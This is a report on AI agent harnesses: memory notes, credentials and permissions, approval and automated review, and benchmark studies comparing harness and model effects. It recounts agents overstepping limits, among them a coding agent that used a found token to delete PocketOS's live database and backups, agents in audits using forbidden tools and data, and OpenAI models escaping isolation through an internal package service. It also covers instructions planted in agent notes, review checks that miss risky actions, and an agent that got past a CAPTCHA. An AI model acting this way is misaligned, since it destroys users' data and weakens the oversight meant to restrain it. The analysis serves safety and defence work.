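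Adding more notes can also hurt. In *ReasoningBank*, success on the shopping tasks fell from 49.7 per cent with notes from one earlier task to 44.4 per cent with notes from four. Shortening the notes is also risky, because a summary may leave out the detail that matters. Zhang, Hu and colleagues describe an older system that rewrote all its notes after each task. At one point it cut them from 18,282 tokens to 122, and accuracy dropped from 66.7 to 57.1 per cent, below the 63.7 per cent the model achieved with no notes. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) reports a comparison in which accuracy was 43.2 per cent with constantly rewritten notes, 50.0 per cent when the harness only added to them and 76.6 per cent with the raw records. A harness can avoid much of this loss by keeping the originals, but it then has more text to store and search.

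### Notes that an outsider has influenced

Hidden instructions in a web page normally affect only the attempt in which the agent reads the page. If the agent writes them into its notes, they can steer later attempts in which it never visits the page, and the model may mistake them for lessons it learned itself. When agents share notes, the instructions can reach all of them.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues deliberately made some or all of the updates to their notes harmful and measured the effect on accuracy. The task was again labelling financial documents, on which the model scored 70.7 per cent without notes and 78.3 per cent with sound ones. With one harmful update in five, it still scored 76.1 per cent. Its score fell below the level without notes only when every update was harmful, in which case it was 66.7 per cent.

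The notes therefore still worked after a fair amount of general damage, but that is weak evidence that they are safe against a planted instruction. An attacker who wants an agent to send one file to the wrong address doesn't need to lower its average accuracy, so a benchmark might show no change.

Because notes are ordinary text, an owner can read them and delete a bad one. This is much easier than removing something a model learned in training. But Wang and colleagues point out that deleting a note does not remove the records of attempts it influenced or any later notes based on those records. An owner who finds a planted instruction has to check those records and notes too.

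## Tools, code execution and credentials

A planted instruction or an honest mistake does damage only when the harness turns the model's response into an action, and the damage depends on the agent's access. Suppose the model working on the shop's billing program produces the command "delete every storage volume with 'billing' in its name". In a chat window, a person reads it and probably ignores it. On an isolated test computer, the command deletes a copy of the data, and the programmer makes another copy. On the live system, under an account that controls only the billing database, it deletes the shop's orders, and the shop can't charge anyone until someone restores them. With an administrator's credential, it also deletes the backups.

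### What an agent can do and undo

The table lists the main powers a harness can give an agent, roughly in order of how hard their effects are to take back.

| Power | In the shop | Can the owner undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| Read | Open the customer records | There is nothing to undo unless the agent passes on what it read |
| Write | Edit the refund code | Usually, if an earlier version survives |
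| Execute | Run a script | Depends on the script |
| Communicate | Email a customer about a refund | No, although a correction can follow |
| Spend | Pay the refund | Sometimes, if the recipient or the bank cooperates |
| Grant access | Create a login for a contractor | The login can go, but not what its holder did with it |

Permission to run code often includes other permissions. An agent that may run any program on a connected computer can write one that sends email, even if its harness has no email tool. Many users grant this permission for convenience. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 5 per cent of active command-line users had told the harness to allow any command without asking, and another 43 per cent had allowed general-purpose programming languages such as Python, which gives the agent nearly the same power.

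The damage an action can do depends on its reach as well as its reversibility. Reach is how many files, systems or people the action can affect. Renaming every file in a project affects many files but is easy to reverse if the project keeps old versions, while emailing one patient's records to a stranger affects one person and can't be reversed. Granting access can widen the reach of later actions. At Anthropic, someone once asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing information, and it chose a role with full control of the cloud account. An automated check blocked the action.

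### Why 99.5 per cent is not safe enough

Suppose that 99.5 per cent of an agent's actions are harmless. The retry formula applies again, with a harmful action in place of a success. If actions are independent, the chance of at least one harmful action among n is

1 − 0.995^n

If each action independently has a 0.5 per cent chance of causing harm, the chance of at least one harmful action is 5 per cent over 10 actions, 39 per cent over 100 and 99.3 per cent over 1,000. For a 90 per cent chance of completing 1,000 actions without harm, each action would need to be about 99.99 per cent likely to be harmless. Rahman and colleagues found that real errors cluster, so some long runs will contain several harmful actions and more runs will contain none than this calculation predicts, though the average will still be five per 1,000 actions.

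A less capable agent might do less damage, because people would not let it take 1,000 actions unsupervised. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users of Claude Code let it run without any approvals in about 20 per cent of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40 per cent. Experienced users were still watching, since they interrupted it in about 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent for new users, but an interruption can come too late to stop an action that takes a second.

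Most mistakes are recoverable. In a sample of 998,481 tool calls by agents built on its models, Anthropic classed 0.8 per cent as irreversible, and 80 per cent came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard. At that rate, a job of 1,000 actions includes about eight that nobody can undo. If those are harmful as often as the rest, the chance that at least one does permanent harm is about 4 per cent. That may be acceptable for someone running one job, but a company that runs 25 has a 63 per cent chance of at least one permanent harm. These figures are rough, since a model classified each action in isolation and could not always tell whether an action was real or part of a test.

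### Nine seconds at PocketOS

On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software car-rental firms use for bookings and payments. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* is the account by Crane, the company's founder. The agent, Claude Opus 4.6 running in the coding tool Cursor, was doing routine work in a staging environment, a practice version of the live system. When a credential didn't match, the agent tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume. It searched for a token that would allow this and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses, but it gave full access to the company's account at its cloud provider, Railway. With a single request, the agent deleted the volume, which held the live database and its backups, in nine seconds.

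The newest backup Crane could restore was three months old. The next morning, people came to collect cars from firms that had no record of their bookings, and Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct the bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) records a 30-hour outage.

The agent's standing instructions prohibited destructive commands unless the user asked for them. When Crane demanded an explanation, the agent said it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment, and listed the rules it had broken. A model's later explanation is weak evidence of why it acted, but the rules did not stop the deletion. Crane concluded that such instructions are "advisory, not enforcing".

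Railway could have prevented the deletion. Abdelwahab, giving Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, writes that users could restrict a token to one project and environment, contrary to what Crane wrote, but that Railway's set-up process did not make this option clear. Anyone who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but a deletion requested by a program took effect at once. Railway also keeps off-site copies for disaster recovery, and it eventually recovered all the data, as Tom's Hardware also reported. Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) announced that deletions requested by programs would have the same 48-hour delay.

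Antipov (2026), in the Russian news report *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, describes an agent running Claude Opus 5 that mistook a live database for a test one and destroyed it. Backups restored only part of the data. According to Landymore (2026), in *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show*, an agent reportedly deleted the final cut of an entire season of a Swedish reality show in October 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* says the agent had access to the production server and erased months of work weeks before the release.

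### How often agents exceed their permissions

News reports can't establish how common such behaviour is, because sessions that go well generally go unreported. In *Auditing Agent Harness Safety*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026) measured how often it occurred in 210 simulated tasks across eight fields, including finance, healthcare and software. The requests were harmless, such as processing a refund. In most tests, a few agents with separate roles shared the work. Every task included tools and records that a given role should not use.

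Liu and colleagues audited the whole record of each run, because an agent can give a correct final answer after opening files it should have left alone. The audit has three layers. The first is whether agents stayed within their permissions for using tools, accessing data and sharing information. The second is whether they completed the task by valid steps, such as opening the right customer's record rather than a similar one. The third is whether they still behaved well when something went wrong, such as a tool failure, an ambiguous request or hidden instructions in a document.

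The tests covered ten combinations of model and harness: seven models in the open-source harness OpenClaw, two Claude models in Claude Code, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 in the company's own coding harness, Codex. In every harness, on average, more than half of the agents working on a task broke at least one rule. The table shows some of the scores, where 1 is the best possible. The score for tools and data falls by 0.30 for each call to a forbidden tool and by 0.15 for each call to an unnecessary one, down to a minimum of zero, so a score of 0.14 does not mean that 14 per cent of actions were permitted.

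| Model and harness | Task completion | Tool permissions | Data permissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro in OpenClaw | 0.56 | 0.85 | 0.71 |
| GPT-5.4 in OpenClaw | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.39 |
| GPT-5.4 in Codex | 0.76 | 0.36 | 0.14 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 in OpenClaw | 0.74 | 0.39 | 0.17 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code | 0.82 | 0.48 | 0.21 |

Agents that completed more of their tasks generally broke more rules, and violations rose with the number of actions, roughly in line with the calculation. Changing the harness could help or hurt. Claude Opus 4.6 completed more tasks and broke fewer rules in Claude Code than in OpenClaw, while GPT-5.4 completed more in Codex but broke more rules because it took many more actions there. Teams did worse than single agents, averaging 0.64 for tools and 0.63 for data, compared with 0.91 and 0.85. Agents in teams usually wrote to the right colleague but included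 information the colleague should not have had. Hidden instructions caused the most trouble, and no combination scored above 0.24 out of 1 when they were present.

These results are weaker evidence of disobedience than the word "violation" suggests. The agents could see their goal, role and tools, but not the rules that the researchers used to score them. A human clerk with the same briefing might also open a file they weren't supposed to. The harness let forbidden calls through so that the researchers could count them. In an average task, summed over the roles, agents had access to about 28 forbidden tools and needed only eight or nine tools. A harness that withheld the forbidden tools would have prevented the most serious tool violations whatever the model tried to do, though it would not have stopped agents from sharing too much information with each other.

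### How a harness can restrain an agent

The oldest of these restraints is to give a job only the access it needs, which security engineers call least privilege. If the token in Crane's file had worked only for web addresses, or only in the staging environment, the same model could have made the same wrong guess and received an error message. Such limits don't depend on the model's judgement. But someone has to work out in advance what each job requires, and because a token that is too narrow stops legitimate work, people are constantly tempted to issue a broad one.

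Short-lived credentials limit how long an agent can use them by mistake. If a token expires after an hour, an agent that finds it in an old file a month later can't use it. Railway now offers agents a connection that uses short-lived tokens and doesn't store them on the user's computer. These tokens still need narrow permissions, because an agent with an administrator's token that lasts an hour can complete a nine-second deletion before it expires.

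Isolation limits an agent's reach even when the agent has a powerful credential or runs code that nobody has inspected. But an agent on a completely sealed computer can't do much work, so the harness usually leaves some openings, and each one is a possible way out. The OpenAI models that escaped in July 2026 had no direct internet access, but they got out through an internal service that supplied them with software packages. OpenAI has since begun putting two separate layers of network control around high-risk work, so that a flaw in one does not open the other.

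The remaining restraint is to ask someone before a consequential action, but people seldom refuse. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97 per cent of permission requests, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with the requests switched off. Most requests are harmless, so a high approval rate is not alarming in itself. To test whether people read the requests, Anthropic had a research company hire 1,053 testers for a coding study and replace one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6 per cent of the time, and their refusal rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. An automated check, in which another model reviews the proposed action, blocked 89 per cent of the same commands.

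The testers had nothing to lose because they weren't working on their own projects, so they may have been more careless than real users. Anthropic was also arguing for a feature of its own product. These caveats don't easily explain the decline over a session, which suggests that a harness should ask for approval rarely, and only about things that matter. Users reject 39 per cent of the plans that Claude Code submits before it starts work, so they do read some of what they are asked to approve.

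Automated review does much worse when the danger is less obvious. In Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the check missed 17 per cent of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted. It usually identified the danger but misclassified it as something the user had agreed to. The check is meant to stop, for example, an agent that meets a login error and begins searching configuration files for other tokens, much as happened at the start of the PocketOS incident. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises an outside test on 128 deliberately ambiguous requests, in which 81 per cent of the risky actions got through. Many of them were edits to files inside the project folder. The harness allows these without review because they are normally easy to reverse, but an edit to a settings file can still change a live system.

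The earlier calculation shows how much these differences matter. Suppose again that 0.5 per cent of actions are harmful, and that a reviewer catches the same share of harmful actions in ordinary work as in these tests.

| Reviewer | Harmful actions that get through, per 1,000 actions | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 99.3% |
| Person, at the testers' rate | 4.3 | 98.7% |
| Automated check that misses 17% | 0.85 | 57% |
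| Automated check that misses 11% | 0.55 | 42% |

Even the best of these checks leaves a substantial risk over a long job. According to Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, Claude works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than it did under the old default, so more can happen before a person looks. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems. Unlike these checks, an undo period doesn't depend on anyone recognising the mistake in advance.

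### When the attacker chooses the harness

Gertler and colleagues cite the largest reported effect of a harness's restraints, a more than 100-fold reduction in how often OpenAI's models attacked systems outside their task. OpenAI built the evaluation behind this figure after the July escape, and had the models work on ExploitGym, a set of challenges in exploiting software flaws. It compared the harness and standing instructions its customers get with the lighter instructions it uses in research. OpenAI also ran its automatic reviewer on records of the July incident and found that the reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each record tested.

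OpenAI calls these experiments preliminary. Its report names the ChatGPT harness in one passage and the Codex harness in another, and gives no attack rates or numbers of runs. Without the rates, it is hard to tell how safe the result is. A 100-fold reduction from 50 per cent would leave a rate of 0.5 per cent, which means a 99.3 per cent chance of at least one attack over 1,000 runs. The same reduction from 1 per cent would leave a rate of 0.01 per cent, which means a chance of about 10 per cent over the same number of runs.

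OpenAI also doesn't separate the effect of the harness from that of the instructions. Even if the instructions were mostly responsible for the result, that wouldn't contradict Crane's experience, because an instruction can make a kind of behaviour much rarer without eliminating it. A large reduction in accidents is useful to a company with thousands of users, but ensuring that an agent never deletes a user's database requires a limit that holds even when the model ignores its instructions.

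None of this restrains an attacker who builds their own harness. They can leave out the cautious instructions, the reviewer and the requests for permission, and give the agent every credential they have stolen. OpenAI's result doesn't predict how that agent would behave, because it measures how often a model attacks outside systems when its task doesn't call for that, and an attacker would ask for the attack directly. The reduction is therefore good evidence about accidents and unintended behaviour among ordinary customers, but almost no evidence about misuse. OpenAI expects criminals to run groups of attacking agents, and calls this a credible near-term threat.

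Some safeguards lie outside the attacker's harness. OpenAI screens customers' requests, including those sent from customers' own harnesses, and tries to block dangerous cyber tasks before they reach the model. An attacker can avoid that screening by running an open-weight model on their own computers, but the restraints on the system they are attacking are harder to avoid. Agents have already used exposed credentials in real intrusions, but a harness can't revive a stolen token that has expired or extend one that opens only one project. Railway's 48-hour delay likewise applies to any program that requests a deletion. But a thief with a valid token may copy the data instead, which Railway can't undo.

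## How much performance comes from the harness and how much from the model

A harness's retries, checks, notes and tools usually come bundled with a model. To measure how much of an agent's success comes from the harness, an experimenter can change only the harness in one experiment and only the model in another. Those two results are enough only if every model responds to a harness in the same way. To test that, the experimenter has to run every model in every harness on the same tasks.

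*Finding the Right Fit* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) did this with five models and four harnesses. The table shows results for two of each on 63 difficult command-line tasks from the Terminal-Bench 4 benchmark. PI is a much plainer harness than OpenHands.

| | OpenHands | PI | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 57.1% | 30.2% | 43.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 49.2% | 60.3% | 54.8% |
| Average | 53.2% | 45.2% | 49.2% |

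On these averages, GPT-6 Astra scores 11 points higher than Claude Opus 5, and OpenHands scores 8 points higher than PI. Claude scored 57.1 per cent in OpenHands, 9.5 points more than the 47.6 it would have scored if the two effects simply added up (the overall average of 49.2, minus 5.6 for the model, plus 4.0 for the harness). Those 9.5 points are the interaction, the part of a score that depends on the particular pairing of model and harness. With an interaction this large, which harness is better depends on the model.

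Li and colleagues trace many of these differences to the way a harness reports failures. In one task, the model Kimi K3 ran an image editor with a script that lacked a quit command. PI sets no time limit on commands, so the agent waited until its 40 minutes ran out. Another harness, openJiuwen, stopped the same kind of command after five minutes and reported this to the model, which worked out what was missing and passed the task. GPT-6 Astra sets its own time limits on more than half of its commands in PI, so it relies less on the harness to set them.

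Scores also vary between runs of the same model in the same harness. *MedicalHarness* (2026) therefore divides the variation in scores into four components: the model, the harness, the interaction between them, and repeated runs. Li and colleagues counted only one run per task, so they can't separate the interaction from variation between runs. The gap between Claude and GPT differed by 38 points between OpenHands and PI, which is hard to attribute to chance, but some of the smaller differences in their study could be due to chance.

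### Measuring a harness in training compute

Developers often improve a model by training it with more computation, so an improvement made outside the model can be measured by how much more training computation would be needed to match it. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) calls this the compute-equivalent gain. If a tool raises a model's benchmark score as much as training it with five times the computation would have, the tool's compute-equivalent gain is 5.

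They estimated the gain from published results for five kinds of enhancement: tools, prompting, scaffolding, choosing among several answers, and generating better training data. Most improved performance more than a fivefold increase in training compute would, and some more than a twentyfold increase would. Adapting the model to use them typically cost less than 1 per cent as much as the original training.

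That 1 per cent excludes the cost of running the enhanced model. According to the research organisation Epoch AI, which collaborated on the paper, most of the enhancements left running costs unchanged, but some raised them by up to about 100 times. Several also involved a little further training, so their gains did not come purely from the harness. Each estimate applies only to benchmarks where the enhancement was relevant, so a web browser that gives a factor of 5 on research questions might give no gain on algebra. The paper gave good reason to think that cheap additions could rival expensive training, but its figures are for the models and much simpler harnesses of 2023.

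### How far apart the models are

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, argue that on long tasks the harness often matters more than the model when the models have similar ability. They tested three models in three harnesses on 100 software repairs, running each combination twice. The minimal harness had no retries or checks. The improved one condensed the record of the work and retried failed tool calls, and the full one also checked each step and could return to an earlier state.

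| | Minimal | Improved | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5% | 56.5% | 65.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0% | 58.5% | 63.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0% | 59.0% | 60.5% |

Moving from the minimal harness to the full one added 8.5 to 13 points, while changing the model within a harness changed the score by at most 5 points. The harness accounted for 7.8 times as much variance (the average squared distance from the mean) as the model. The order of the models also changed in six of nine comparisons, though three of those reversals depend on a lead of half a point, or one run in 200.

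The factor of 7.8 depends heavily on the choice of models, and Zhang and colleagues don't claim that it is universal. They picked these three models because a leaderboard ranked them close together. Adding a fourth model that scored 20 points below the others' average in every harness would reverse the result, making the variance between models about four times the variance between harnesses.

Huang and Sun (2026), in *Does the Harness Matter?*, found the opposite with a wider range of models. They used Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of professional work on computers, and had built a small harness for it called ALE-Claw. Different models in one harness scored up to 18 points apart, while changing the harness changed the same model's score by only 5 or 6 points.

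Other experiments fit the same explanation. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) tested two models in three harnesses on 50 command-line tasks. *Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models in seven harnesses on 274 general work tasks, such as updating business records. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) tested seven models in three harnesses on the 45 hardest repairs in SWE-bench Verified. The table gives the gap between the best and worst scores, in percentage points.

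| Study | Same model, different harnesses | Same harness, different models |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 8.5–13 | 2.5–5 |
| Vats and Golev | 2–8 | 4–10 |
| Huang and Sun | 5–6 | 18 |
| Yao and colleagues | 5–9.5 for nine models, 39 for the tenth | 11–15 in five harnesses, 33 and 46 in the others |
| Li and colleagues, Terminal-Bench 4 | 6–27 | 43–54 |
| Liu and Han | 4–14 | 51–60 |

In most studies, changing the harness changes scores by 5 to 15 points. Changing the model changes them by anywhere from 2.5 to 60 points, because some researchers compared models of nearly equal ability and others compared small, cheap models with the best available. Much of the disagreement about which matters more therefore comes from the choice of models.

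Some of the harness effect is also noise. When Liu and Han reran agents with nothing changed, typically 13 per cent of the tasks switched between pass and fail. Changing the harness also switched 13 per cent, and changing the model switched 26 per cent. They calculate that with only 45 tasks, a real difference of 13 points would be statistically significant about half the time. On a set of 445 easier repairs, Claude Code and a minimal harness called mini-SWE-agent differed by an average of 0.2 points across four models.

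But particular pairings of harness and model did differ. On the larger set, the harness OpenCode trailed the other two by 8 to 9 points with the model Qwen3.8-27B. OpenCode did not ask the model to continue when a reply hit the length limit, and nearly all the attempts that ended this way failed. On the hard set, OpenCode led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash.

### What the simpler harness already does

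Like the comparison of 17 verification designs, these studies start from agents that already work, so they provide little evidence about how much a model gains from having any harness at all. Even mini-SWE-agent, which gives a model only a command line, lets the model run its code, read the error and try again.

METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) reports that commercial harnesses may add little over METR's own. METR, which measures AI systems' time horizons, ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and in its own simple loop. When it resampled the results many times, Claude Code came out ahead in 50.7 per cent of the samples, which is no better than a coin toss. With GPT-5, OpenAI's Codex beat METR's own, more elaborate harness in only 14.5 per cent of the samples.

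The test may have been slightly unfair to the commercial products, which are designed for users who check in from time to time. GPT-5 in Codex often finished by offering further help, though there was no user to reply. Still, earlier tests with other models also found no major improvement, and giving Claude Code four times as many tokens barely changed its result.

A more limited baseline leaves more room for improvement. The benchmark ARC-AGI-3 asks agents to work out the rules of unfamiliar games, and its standard harness is deliberately generic, with no tools or special features. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* reports that the same model reached 38.3 per cent after OpenAI kept the model's earlier reasoning and summarised the record when it grew long. The gain was large because an agent that keeps losing its reasoning has to rediscover the rules of the game.

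*Beyond the Model* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested which additions help by adding five components to mini-SWE-agent, separately and then together. The agent had to write a program from scratch that behaved like an existing one, and was scored on hidden tests.

| Addition | Change with Qwen3.7-Max | Change with DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Tools for reading, editing and finding files | +4.6 | +3.5 |
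| A to-do list for planning | Small gain | Small gain |
| Instructions the model can load when needed | Gain | Larger gain |
| Helper agents designed for this kind of task | +5.9 | +4.5 |
| General-purpose helper agents | Loss | Loss |
| Condensing the record | −4.9 | −3.9 |
| Everything together | +7.4 | +6.2 |

The gains from different parts of the harness overlap. With Qwen, the file tools and specialised helpers added a total of 10.5 points when tested separately, but the full set added only 7.4. Condensing the record hurt performance because the agent lost details of what the program had to do, although it also cut the amount of text the model read by more than half. The same operation helped on ARC-AGI-3, so whether a part helps depends on the setting.

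The harness with all the components changed how the agents explored the programs they were copying. When copying the program jq in mini-SWE-agent, Qwen ran the original 133 times to see how it behaved, and its copy passed 25 per cent of the tests. In the full harness, Qwen ran the original 43 times, and its copy passed 68 per cent. On another program, Qwen had explored too little in mini-SWE-agent, and the full harness led it to explore more. Across all tasks, the full harness increased the text that Qwen read by only 16 per cent, so the improvement did not come mainly from a larger budget.

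### Specialised harnesses and cost

The strongest claims for harnesses come from leaderboards. In *Just a Wrapper?*, Gundlach, Brown and colleagues (2026) analysed data from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard on the accuracy and cost of 18 models, using benchmarks ranging from scientific programming to booking flights. Most benchmarks had both a general-purpose harness and a specialised one. In the most extreme cases, switching from the general-purpose harness to the specialised one gave the same accuracy for about a hundredth of the price. They estimate that the price of a given level of performance falls about tenfold a year, so such a switch would be worth two years of progress.

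They also used a regression, which fits a formula to the results and measures how much of the variation the formula explains. The benchmark and the price of a run together explained about 52 per cent of the variation in accuracy. Adding the harness to the formula raised that share by more than adding the model did.

This evidence is weaker than it sounds. Most of the harnesses appear on only one benchmark, so the formula can give each of them an effect tailored to that benchmark. But it has to give each model a single effect across all the benchmarks, so a model that is good at programming but bad at browsing will seem to matter less than it does. Gundlach and colleagues also warn that the specialised harnesses may be overfitted, meaning they suit the benchmark's particular tasks and would do worse on similar work elsewhere. Their comparison does show that changing the harness can reorder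 models. On GAIA, a set of research questions, two models had only a 58 per cent chance of keeping their order.

Results from the Terminal-Bench 2.0 leaderboard have a similar weakness, because different teams submitted them and some had worked harder than others on fitting their harness to the test. *How good is your harness?* finds that choosing the best harness on the leaderboard raises the score about as much as choosing the best model. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) notes that GPT-5 scored 33.9 per cent there in one harness and 49.6 per cent in another.

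A harness can also score badly because it is poorly connected to the benchmark. Liu and Han cite another team's study in which one harness scored 19.1 per cent with a minimal adapter to the benchmark and 73.4 per cent with a complete one. In Liu and Han's own early runs, the DeepSeek and Qwen models downloaded the published repair from GitHub in 71 per cent of attempts. They discarded those runs and cut off internet access. If such downloads were allowed, a harness with better web search could score higher without making the agent any better at repairing software.

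Harnesses differ most in token use, although the largest reported differences may be unreliable. Vats and Golev report that OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose, another harness, with little difference in success. Their figures imply that Goose used about 750 tokens per turn, which is suspiciously low for a harness that resends the record each time. They acknowledge that the harnesses may count tokens differently. In tests by Yao and colleagues, Goose averaged 249,000 tokens per task and OpenCode averaged 331,000.

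Smaller cost differences seem better supported. Liu and Han calculated costs from the tokens used in each run and found that the most expensive harness cost 3 to 4 times as much as the cheapest with one model, but less than 10 per cent more with another. The research centre imec found that the choice of harness and model could double the cost of a solved coding task, from $0.35 to $0.70. In Li and colleagues' Terminal-Bench runs, GPT-6 Astra cost $4.66 per task in PI and $19.94 in DeepSeek's harness, where it also solved fewer tasks. The cost per solved task was therefore about $8 in PI and $38 in DeepSeek's harness. A study that reported only success rates would show an 8-point gap between these two harnesses but miss the roughly fivefold difference in cost per solved task.

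### Do better models need harnesses less?

A harness may substitute for ability. For example, a model that already runs the tests will gain little from a harness that prompts it to run them. Or a harness may complement ability, because some tools, such as those for managing a large project, might help only a model capable enough to use them.

The results of Yao and colleagues support substitution. Among their ten models, scores tended to vary less between harnesses for models with higher averages. The rank correlation was −0.76, where −1 would mean that the pattern had no exceptions. It was still −0.67 without Qwen3.8-27B, which scored 65.1 in OpenCode and 25.9 in Goose. Qwen kept trying to call a file-reading tool that Goose did not have, while other models read the files through the command line.

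Hu and colleagues tested the idea within two model families, which makes weak and strong models easier to compare. On software repairs, OpenCode's advantage over mini-SWE-agent shrank from about 6 points with the weakest of five Qwen models to 2.7 with the strongest. The pattern in the DeepSeek family was less regular. The old DeepSeek-R1 gained little from OpenCode, the middle models gained more, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro gained only 0.6 points.

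The results were different on two harder kinds of work. Only the newest models consistently did better in OpenCode when writing a program from scratch, and the weaker models again gained nothing reliable on open-ended tasks using existing software projects. Hu and colleagues suggest that a complex harness helps a model only above some threshold of ability, and that the help fades once the model can manage without it. The same harness could therefore make up for limited ability on an easy task but add to existing ability on a hard one. The samples had only 70 and 54 tasks, so the exact threshold for each model is uncertain.

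Some of the apparent disagreement comes from the units used to measure gains. A harness that doubles the odds of success raises a success rate of 50 per cent to 67, but a rate of 2 per cent only to about 4 and a rate of 95 per cent to about 97. On Terminal-Bench 4, the best harness beat the worst by 27 percentage points for Claude Opus 5, 17 for Kimi K3 and 6 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. The strongest model gained the most points, but the odds of success roughly tripled for all three. DeepSeek's figure is based on only two successes in one harness and six in another. Similarly, AISI's larger budgets multiplied the time horizons of older and newer models by about the same factor.

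This can't explain the pattern Yao and colleagues found, because most of their scores lie between 50 and 73, where points and odds rise almost in step. Their result could still partly reflect which models they chose, and they ran each combination only once. *PolyWorkBench* (2026), which tests long tasks involving several languages, contains a clear counterexample. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 92.3 per cent in Claude Code and 69.8 per cent in Codex, while GLM-5.1's score varied by less than a point across four harnesses.

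A model's habits may matter as much as its capability. OpenHands ended 48 of Kimi K3's attempts because the model kept sending the same incomplete edit request. It didn't make this mistake in openJiuwen, where writing and editing were separate tools. Some habits may come from training in a particular harness. Gundlach and colleagues suspect that Anthropic benefits from developing Claude and Claude Code together, though their data can't confirm it. But a developer's own harness isn't always the best one for its model. In tests by Li and colleagues, Claude did best in Claude Code on two of three benchmarks, and GPT-6 Astra never did best in Codex.

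### What a moderately reliable model gains

If harnesses mainly substitute for ability, already released models deserve the most attention. A better harness would bring an old open-weight model closer to the newest closed ones, and a safety test in a poor harness would understate the weaker model's abilities most. AISLE makes this kind of claim when it says the system matters more than the model in finding software flaws. If harnesses mainly complement ability, an old model's danger should stay closer to what testers measured, and the larger jump would come when someone puts a new model into an existing harness.

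The evidence suggests that performance comes from both the model and the harness, but that the harness can add only so much. A model that already succeeds on some tasks of a given kind can gain 5 to 15 points from a better general-purpose harness, which is similar to the gain from adding a separate critic. The gain is sometimes larger, as when Kimi K3 went from 11 to 29 per cent on Terminal-Bench 4. But on those same tasks, DeepSeek V4 Pro solved at most 10 per cent in any harness studied, while GPT-6 Astra solved at least 49 per cent in all of them.

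Kimi is still not dependable at a 29 per cent success rate, but someone running a retry loop would need about 3.5 attempts per success instead of nine. Choosing the right harness in advance takes some testing. Yao and colleagues picked the best harness for each model on one set of tasks and tried it on another. This raised the share of tasks completed in full by less than 3 percentage points compared with using one good harness for every model.

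Almost all of this evidence comes from software repair and office work. Only six of the 50 tasks used by Vats and Golev involved security. Each of the three harnesses was tested 12 times on those six tasks and succeeded at most twice (17 per cent), which is too few successes to show whether harnesses matter more or less for attacks than for repairs.

A success rate also doesn't show how the agent succeeded. In one of Li and colleagues' tasks, GPT-6 Astra encountered a CAPTCHA, a test websites use to block automated programs. In three harnesses, the model stopped and asked the user to complete the test. Two ended the attempt there, and the benchmark recorded a failure. The third, openJiuwen, automatically sent a message telling the model to continue. The model then installed speech-recognition software, transcribed the audio version of the test and passed, and the benchmark recorded a success.

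## The dispute over small models and software vulnerabilities

In April 2026, a public dispute about security arose over how much of an AI system's capability comes from the model and how much from the harness. On 7 April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but gave it only to selected companies and open-source developers, through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could repair important software before attackers had a comparable tool. Within two days, AISLE replied that small open-weight models could recover much of the same analysis, which, if true, would mean that withholding one model protects very little.

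*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reported that Mythos had found previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. It described only a few, because more than 99 per cent had not yet been patched. The dispute centred on two of these. One was a 27-year-old flaw in the operating system OpenBSD that let an attacker crash a machine over the network. The other was a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD that gave an attacker complete control of some servers, and Mythos wrote a working attack on it with no human help after the initial request.

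Anthropic's own harness was simple. It ran Claude Code in a sealed environment with the target program and its source code, and gave it a short request to find a vulnerability. The model ranked the files by how likely they were to contain one, and separate agents then examined different files, running the program to test their suspicions. A final agent reread each report and discarded trivial ones. A thousand runs on OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 and produced several dozen findings. The run that found the 27-year-old flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would find it.

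### AISLE's test on isolated code

In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort argued that the lasting advantage in this work is "the system, not the model". Fort has a commercial interest in this view, having founded AISLE, whose system uses models from several developers.

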